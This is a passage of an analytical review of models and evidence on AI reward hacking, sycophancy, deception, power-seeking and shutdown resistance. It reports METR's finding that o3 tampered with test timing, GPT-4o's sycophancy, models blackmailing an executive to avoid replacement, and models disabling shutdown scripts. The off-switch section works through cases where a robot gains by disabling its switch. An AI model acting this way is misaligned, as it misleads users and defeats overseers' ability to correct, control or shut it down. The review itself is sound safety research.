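Early evidence came mostly from games and simulations. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonuses instead of following the course. They also report that Pan and colleagues constructed flawed rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Because Pan and colleagues chose the flaws, their experiments show that reward hacking can occur but not how often it does.

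Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied a system closer to real chatbots in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which first appeared in 2022. They used a "gold standard" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its judgements, and then optimised a language model against those. As Karwowski and colleagues summarise the results, the language model's performance by the gold standard rose and then fell. The effect was weaker when the reward models were larger or had more training data.

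This finding supports the link between strong optimisation and harm, as well as the result itself, because the experimenters controlled how far they optimised and could measure the true value at each stage. But the true value was another program's score, and people might have judged the same answers differently. The finding may also indirectly confirm claims about systems trained on human judgements, depending on whether the same kind of error occurs in those systems.

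Kwa and colleagues investigated what kind of error real reward models might have. They tested two openly available reward models. One scored 16,000 texts generated by a language model, and its scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. If 1 per cent of a language model's outputs were the best string they found, its average score would rise by less than 0.03 and its KL divergence would exceed 13. The freak answer in the earlier example, by contrast, raised the average score a lot with only a tiny divergence. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

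If the errors have light tails, the theorem about heavy tails does not explain why Gao and colleagues saw performance fall. Kwa and colleagues allow that the reward models in that experiment might have had heavy-tailed errors, but they think performance more likely fell because the error depends on the true value. If so, their own main model does not explain the fall, just as the closed till would not explain longer waiting times in the supermarket if broken card readers had caused them.

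Deployed systems are better evidence that the result occurs, but they make its cause harder to establish. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company reported that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

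This account supports part of the core as well as the result, since developers gave more weight to a proxy and the model's behaviour got worse. It is weaker evidence for the link, because OpenAI made several changes at once. The company also changed which proxy the model was optimising, whereas the theorem concerns a system that optimises one proxy harder. It then began to withdraw the update within days, a kind of correction that most of the idealised models leave out.

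METR, an American organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that some models got high scores on programming tasks by exploiting the scoring code instead of doing the work. For example, when METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster, the model interfered with how the test measured time. METR found such behaviour in about 30 per cent of o3's runs on one set of tasks and less than 1 per cent on another.

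The rate was higher on tasks where the model could see the scoring code. This fits the narrower theorem, because a system that can read the code can find more ways to score highly without doing the task. But the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways. METR's findings are good evidence for the result, since high scores did not always reflect good work. They do not establish that strong optimisation during training caused the cheating, because METR tested finished models and did not vary their training.

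### False beliefs as a rival explanation

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, derive similar failures from different core assumptions. In their models, a system chooses the best action according to its own beliefs but can't represent the world accurately. They apply these models to sycophancy, confident falsehoods and deception.

In the sycophancy model, a system can either agree with a mistaken user or correct the user. Users approve of agreement with probability p and of correction with probability q. The system's false belief is that these two probabilities must add up to 1, so it can't represent users who like both kinds of answer or neither. If it agrees in a share s of its answers, the chance of approval that it learns to expect from agreeing is

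s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − q)

It agrees whenever this is above one half.

Suppose that users approve of agreement 70 per cent of the time and of correction 80 per cent of the time. A system with accurate beliefs would correct its users. Now suppose that a system falsely believes these two rates must add up to 100 per cent. If it always agrees, it will estimate the approval rate for agreement at 70 per cent and keep agreeing. If it always corrects, it will estimate that rate at 20 per cent and keep correcting. Its long-run behaviour therefore depends on whether it starts out agreeing more or less than 60 per cent of the time.

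| Approval of agreeing | Approval of correcting | With accurate beliefs | With the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Agrees | Agrees |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Corrects | Corrects |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | Corrects | Keeps doing whichever it started with |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | Corrects | Switches back and forth |

In the top row, users reward flattery more than honesty, so a flawed proxy is enough to explain the sycophancy. The false belief makes a difference only in the last two rows, where honest answers earn more approval and the system may flatter users anyway. The GPT-4o case can't show which explanation is right, because OpenAI thought that users' ratings may have favoured agreeable answers.

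Xu and colleagues tested the model on six language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. They simulated approval for 100 combinations of the two probabilities. In each run, a language model answered 50 queries that contained factual errors, with up to ten of its latest answers and their outcomes in view. The language models mostly answered honestly when only honesty usually earned approval, and mostly flattered when only flattery did. When both usually earned approval, the outcome varied widely. When neither did, the language models switched between honesty and flattery most often.

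This matches all four rows of the table, but so does a much simpler rule, in which the system keeps giving the same kind of answer while that kind has recently earned approval more than half the time, and otherwise switches. The rule includes no belief that the approval rates for agreement and correction must add up to 1. Xu and colleagues conclude that their results rule out the standard account, in which a system has accurate beliefs about its environment. The results do count against a system that already knows both approval rates. But a system that has seen only ten recent outcomes, perhaps all for one kind of answer, can't know both rates, even if it can represent them.

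To study deception, the researchers gave the models a game in which honesty earns 10 points, undetected deception earns 100 and detected deception loses 100. Deception earns more than honesty on average only if the chance of detection is below 0.45. In their theory, a system that can't represent a chance that high will keep deceiving however often people catch it. They tested this with instructions that simulated three beliefs about the chance of detection: that it was at most 0.1, at least 0.9, or between 0.1 and 0.6.

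The models deceived almost every time with the overconfident instructions, even when detection was nearly certain, and almost never with the pessimistic ones, even when nobody would have caught them. With the third set, deception became less common as the true risk rose but often did not disappear. These results support the link between a belief and the behaviour that follows from it. They are not evidence that training gives deployed systems such beliefs, because the experimenters supplied the beliefs and did not retrain any models. A model that follows its instructions faithfully would produce much the same results.

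The two explanations may also overlap. Xu and colleagues describe the false belief as a cause of a Goodhart-style failure when it combines with an imperfect reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers flawed rewards and flawed models of the world in a single theory. For world models, it proves an impossibility result like that of Skalse and colleagues, but finds no equivalent of their reassuring result about finite sets of policies. If both kinds of flaw can cause the same failures, a failure such as sycophancy is weak evidence of which flaw caused it.

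Researchers could separate them by training copies of a language model with approval rates like those in the third row of the table, where honest answers are approved slightly more often than flattering ones and both are usually approved. Some copies would start out flattering and others honest, and all would have to try both kinds of answer enough times to learn how often each is approved. If a flawed measure is the only problem, every copy should become honest. If the copies that started out flattering kept flattering, that would be evidence for the false belief.

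## Models of AI systems that seek power or resist shutdown, 2016 to 2026

The models of flawed measures each start from a particular mismatch between a system's goal and what people want. Another family of models is supposed to need less detail. These models share the result that a capable system with almost any goal would gather resources, keep its options open and avoid shutdown, because doing so helps it achieve that goal. This idea, known as instrumental convergence, goes back to essays by Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. For example, a robot that has to collect a parcel has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no wish to survive, because it can't collect the parcel once it is off.

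### Taking resources from regions that don't matter

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in a universe of separate regions. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest total value. Resources such as energy or technology let it do things it otherwise couldn't, and it can take them from one region and use them in another.

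Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, and that taking resources from it yields more than the taking uses up. If the surplus lets the agent do better elsewhere than it could without outside resources, every optimal plan involves taking resources from that region. The theorem also covers an agent that cares about the region a little. With invented numbers, suppose the extra resources would raise the value of everything else from 10 to 16. The agent will still take them if the region's best and worst states differ by only 4 in value to the agent, but the theorem doesn't apply if they differ by 8.

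Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of ones and zeros. The agent can burn a digit, destroying it to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a digit. It wants as many ones as possible, and may give some regions more weight than others. Suppose people live in a region that reads 1, 1, 0 and like it that way, and the only other region reads 0, 0, 0. An agent that gives the people's region no weight burns all three digits there and turns the other region into 1, 1, 1. An agent that gives the people's region twice the weight of the other turns the people's region into 1, 1, 1, which they didn't want either.

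In the model, an agent that can take energy from space still takes the Earth's, unless it would lose more than it gained by doing so. It trades with people only while trade yields more than force would. The model was partly a reply to people who expect powerful systems to ignore us because space has far more energy than Earth.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are mathematically easy and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. In their model, extra resources can never hurt the agent and only final states matter to it, so the model cannot naturally represent an agent that objects to taking things without permission. They also acknowledge that no practical system could find the best of all plans, and that a real system would be part of its environment rather than separate from it.

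### Three quarters of all goals

The best-known theorems concern how many goals make a given action optimal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents that move between states and collect a reward in each. They represented a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to every state, and asked which moves are best for most reward functions.

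Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. The agent is patient enough that only the permanent outcome matters. If we draw the four rewards independently from one continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best for three quarters of reward functions. If staying on offered a choice of a hundred outcomes, it would be best for about 99 per cent.

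The theorem counts rearrangements of rewards, so it doesn't require the rewards to be drawn at random. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest reward somewhere other than shutdown. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour a move if, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many of their rearrangements favour it as favour the alternative. They prove that, under some further conditions, most reward functions favour a move when the outcomes it leaves open include a copy of those the alternative leaves open. In the video game Pac-Man, death leads to one frozen screen and survival to thousands of possible futures, so most reward functions favour survival, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

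They define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the best reward it could achieve from there, averaged over reward functions. If rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a state that leads to a single permanent outcome has a power of 0.5, and one that offers a choice of three has a power of 0.75. This definition doesn't guarantee that seeking power is optimal. In one small environment they describe, moving to a state with a power of 3/4 is best for only a third of reward functions, while moving to one with a power of 2/3 is best for the rest.

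Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that an agent doesn't have to choose optimally to tend to seek power. It only has to be retargetable, meaning that swapping the values of outcomes can redirect its choice. This covers any agent whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. Even an agent that always picked the worst outcome would stay on for three quarters of reward functions, because the lowest reward, like the highest, is usually somewhere other than shutdown. The result is very general, but counting reward functions doesn't by itself explain why more intelligent systems should be more dangerous, since intelligence matters only if it increases the number of outcomes a system can bring about.

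The results depend on how the goals are randomly chosen. In the table, each reward is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and each row after the first shows the example with one change.

| Change to the example | Share of reward functions for which staying on is best |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Designers add 0.5 to the reward for shutdown | 27% |
| The three outcomes of staying on always have equal rewards | 50% |
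| Chance, not the agent, picks one of the three | 50% |
| Shutdown leads to a choice of nine outcomes | 25% |

In the second row, 18 of every 24 rearrangements still favour staying on, but the designers have made those 18 less likely than the other six. Turner and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad forms of power-seeking. They also say that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

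### Goals that training leaves open

Developers don't pick goals at random, so Krakovna and Kramar tried to take training into account in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They considered every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible, and assumed that the agent learns one of these at random.

More than one goal may fit an agent's behaviour in training. In a game called CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

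Krakovna and Kramar then imagined an agent that can shut down in a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. The training data place no limits on the rewards in this new territory, so they can still be rearranged in any way. If staying on gives access to *n* states that the agent can keep revisiting, avoiding shutdown is better under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals. With *n* = 3, this is three quarters again. The true share may be higher, because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once in this model. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, rewards of 1 at every step add up to 10, so immediate shutdown would be better only if its reward were more than 10.

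The model still assigns rewards at random, but only to situations the agent has never encountered. CoinRun supports this assumption only weakly, because the agent's mistaken goal was closely related to what it had done in training. A robot that has learned to stop when someone presses a red button in one building will probably stop in the next building too, even though nothing in its training data logically requires this. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal and the complete break with training among the assumptions they would like others to relax.

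### A robot that benefits from a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reaches the opposite conclusion using a different model, in which a robot wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −3 to the person, and only the person knows which. Acting at once is worth −0.5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the person allows the action when it is worth +2 and vetoes it when it is worth −3, so deferring is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

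The result changes if the person makes mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth 1 − 2.5*e*, and the robot does better to switch itself off once *e* is above 0.4. If the action is worth +3 or −2 instead, acting at once is worth 0.5 and deferring is worth 1.5 − 2.5*e*, so the robot does better to ignore the switch once *e* is above 0.4. A robot that is certain the action is good has nothing to learn from the person, so even a small chance of a mistaken veto is a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, for example when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool.

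*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, a variant published in 2017, points out that too much uncertainty is also a problem, because a very uncertain robot will keep asking and be too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the person as sending the robot a message, and finds that the person has no incentive to lie.

This game differs from the power-seeking theorems in assuming that the robot can learn something about its own goal from the person's decision. Suppose instead that the action is worth +2 to the robot whatever the person thinks, and that the person will veto it half the time. Deferring is then worth 1 and acting is worth 2, so the robot should disable the switch. In the model of Turner and colleagues, the agent knows its reward function, there is no person, and shutdown is a state like any other.

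The off-switch game therefore provides a test that another theorem of the same kind wouldn't. Levins likewise learned more by removing the uncertain environment from his niche models than by deriving broad niches again. But the game's result isn't a forecast, because it assumes a robot that wants whatever is best for people. Developers are trying to build such a robot, and the game doesn't show that they can.

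### Objections to the theorems

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems fall well short of the conclusion people draw from them. Showing that power would help with many goals doesn't show that many agents would pursue it, much less that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. More money would help most of us with our goals, but few of us would rob a bank even if we could get away with it, because we also care about other things.

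This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the theorems as sufficient. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do model agents taking resources, but their theorems guarantee this only in regions that the agent cares little about.

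Thorstad also shows that describing shutdown differently can reverse the count. Suppose that instead of shutting down, an agent can enter "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that it can never leave. In these states it might, for example, count different numbers of sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour entering it, as in the last row of the table. Thorstad sees a dilemma for defenders of the count. If they accept this result, developers could remove the danger by offering Dreamland to their systems. If they reply that a sensible agent would treat all the dreams as much the same, they have stopped relying on the count.

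The first half of the dilemma isn't very worrying for defenders, because nobody would want to use an agent that preferred Dreamland, since it would go there at once and do no work. The second half is harder to answer. Defenders could say that the outcomes of staying on differ in ways that are likely to matter to an agent, whereas imaginary sheep are all much alike. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what agents want, and the count was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

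Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about an agent by considering other arrangements of its rewards. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could not easily have had the opposite preference, even though it is one of only two possible arrangements. Thorstad expects a very intelligent system to learn enough about morality to make disastrous rearrangements similarly unlikely. In support, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and reports that it refused.

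The objection is sound, and the second row of the table is a simple version of it. The conversation with GPT-4o adds little, because a system that describes the right choice may still fail to make it. The models that METR caught interfering with their tests could presumably have explained why cheating was wrong.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that agents' desires are random, and asks what rational agents would then tend to do. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, and another towards preserving one's current desires, as Bostrom had predicted. Whether they would tend to seek power is less clear. In an online discussion, Gallow explained that more plans begin by seeking power, since power allows more choices later, but that these plans are also less predictable. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

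In the fourth row of the table, the agent can't control which of the three outcomes follows from staying on, and the advantage of having three disappears. With more alternatives, chance becomes a disadvantage. An agent with random rewards, offered two certain outcomes and a coin toss between two others, prefers the coin toss only 29 per cent of the time, compared with a third for each option if all three were certain.

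A defender might answer that power is control, so a powerful agent is less exposed to chance. This is reasonable for an agent that already has power, but one still seeking it may fail, and may lose what it has by trying.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in instrumental convergence but it may not predict much, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its goals. If one option leads to outcomes A or B and another to C or D, which gives more power depends on what the agent wants. An option that leads to any of the four is at least as good as either, whatever the agent wants. Tarsney therefore finds that convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If so, it will be hard to test on systems with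 limited power, which are the ones researchers can study safely.

### The assumption that does the work

These theorems are not independent pieces of evidence. Turner and Tadepalli both worked on the 2019 article, and Krakovna and Kramar's proof applies a theorem from the 2022 one. Thorstad observes that most power-seeking theorems build on the same original model, with Benson-Tilsen and Soares's as an exception.

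This hardly matters for the implication claim, because Turner and Tadepalli replaced a particular model with a general condition, roughly as Räz did for predators and prey.

But the condition is about the agent's goals. In the counting theorems, an agent's goal is no more likely to favour shutdown than any other single outcome. In the model with regions, the agent's goal gives too little weight to what happens where people live. Neither model gives the agent a goal that depends on what people want done with the off switch or with their resources. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a robot such a goal, it deferred to the person, as long as it was uncertain about what the person wanted and the person was competent.

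So the claim that almost any goal leads to resistance isn't a robust theorem. A narrower claim is that, other things equal, a system that plans ahead will avoid shutdown and gather resources if doing so helps it achieve its goals and its concern for people's wishes doesn't outweigh the gain. Like the surviving claim about flawed measures, this is close to a tautology. The theorems are useful because they show how little else is needed. Whether training produces systems with too little concern for people's wishes is an empirical question that the mathematics can't answer.

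### Varying the agents in a story

In 2021 Andrew Critch, who had also worked on the 2019 article with Turner, made a robustness argument about scenarios. He described companies that automate their management and production and increasingly trade with one another, until people can no longer follow or stop what the companies do. He varied which jobs machines take over first and how the companies are organised, and people lost control in every version. He argued that if one company held back, competitors would take its place, so the outcome doesn't depend on any particular system seeking power.

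Critch's scenarios drop an assumption that the theorems share, that the danger comes from a single agent pursuing its goal. This is a bigger change than moving from one set of reward functions to another. But Critch wrote all the versions himself, and in each of them competition is strong and governments act too late. Agreement among stories is also weaker than agreement among derivations, because a story's ending need not follow from its assumptions. At best, the scenarios provide a how-possibly explanation. Evidence could support one part of them, the claim that competitors replace any company that holds back, for example by showing that companies that accept costly safety limits lose customers to companies that don't.

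### Experiments with language models

Researchers have also looked for this behaviour in language models. In a study of what it called agentic misalignment, published in June 2025, Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs. A threat of replacement, or a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction, could be enough on its own to produce harmful behaviour. When the researchers removed both, models hardly ever misbehaved.

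Removing the suspected causes gives better evidence than the blackmail rate alone. It suggests that the threat and the conflict mattered in these scenarios, but it doesn't show why. The models may have worked out that replacement would prevent them from reaching their goal, or they may have continued a story whose clues pointed towards blackmail. The researchers designed the scenarios to leave few alternatives to blackmail, so the rates don't indicate how often deployed systems would behave this way.

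Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, tested shutdown more directly. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model worked through a series of simple questions. Partway through, it received a warning that asking for the next question would trigger a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions, for instance by disabling the script. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes resisted despite an explicit instruction not to interfere, at rates of up to 97 per cent.

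However, the models differed greatly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether resistance in some situations implies resistance where the consequences would be catastrophic. A model that evades a shutdown script to finish a quiz may have no tendency to do so when lives are at stake.

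The models' behaviour also depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. Surprisingly, they obeyed this instruction less often when it appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's message. The theorems give no obvious reason why its position should matter.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in Palisade's setup. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they told it clearly that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, it stopped resisting.

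This is strong evidence against a general drive to survive in that model and setting, since such a drive should have persisted under the clearer instruction. Unclear instructions may not explain every case, because some OpenAI models had still often resisted when Palisade told them that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Unclear instructions are also not really a rival explanation to the narrower theorem, since a model that avoids shutdown because it has a task to finish is doing what the parcel robot does. Once the instructions put shutdown first, staying on no longer serves the model's goal, and the theorem gives no reason to expect resistance.

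The experiments therefore provide some evidence that an unfinished task leads to resistance, at least in a few models. The evidence would be stronger if models also stopped resisting when they knew that another program would finish the task. The experiments hardly test the broader claim that most goals lead to resistance, because the researchers supplied the goals through instructions. To test that claim, researchers would have to train many systems towards different goals and give them all the same chance to shut down, without instructing them which choice to make.

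A similar result can also have a different cause. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which language models acted to preserve other models. The article suggested that the models might be imitating human protectiveness, which is common in their training text, and the researchers raised the possibility of a general aversion to harming other agents. Protecting another model usually doesn't help a model with its own task. If either explanation is right, systems can resist shutdown for reasons that have little to do with resources, options or power.
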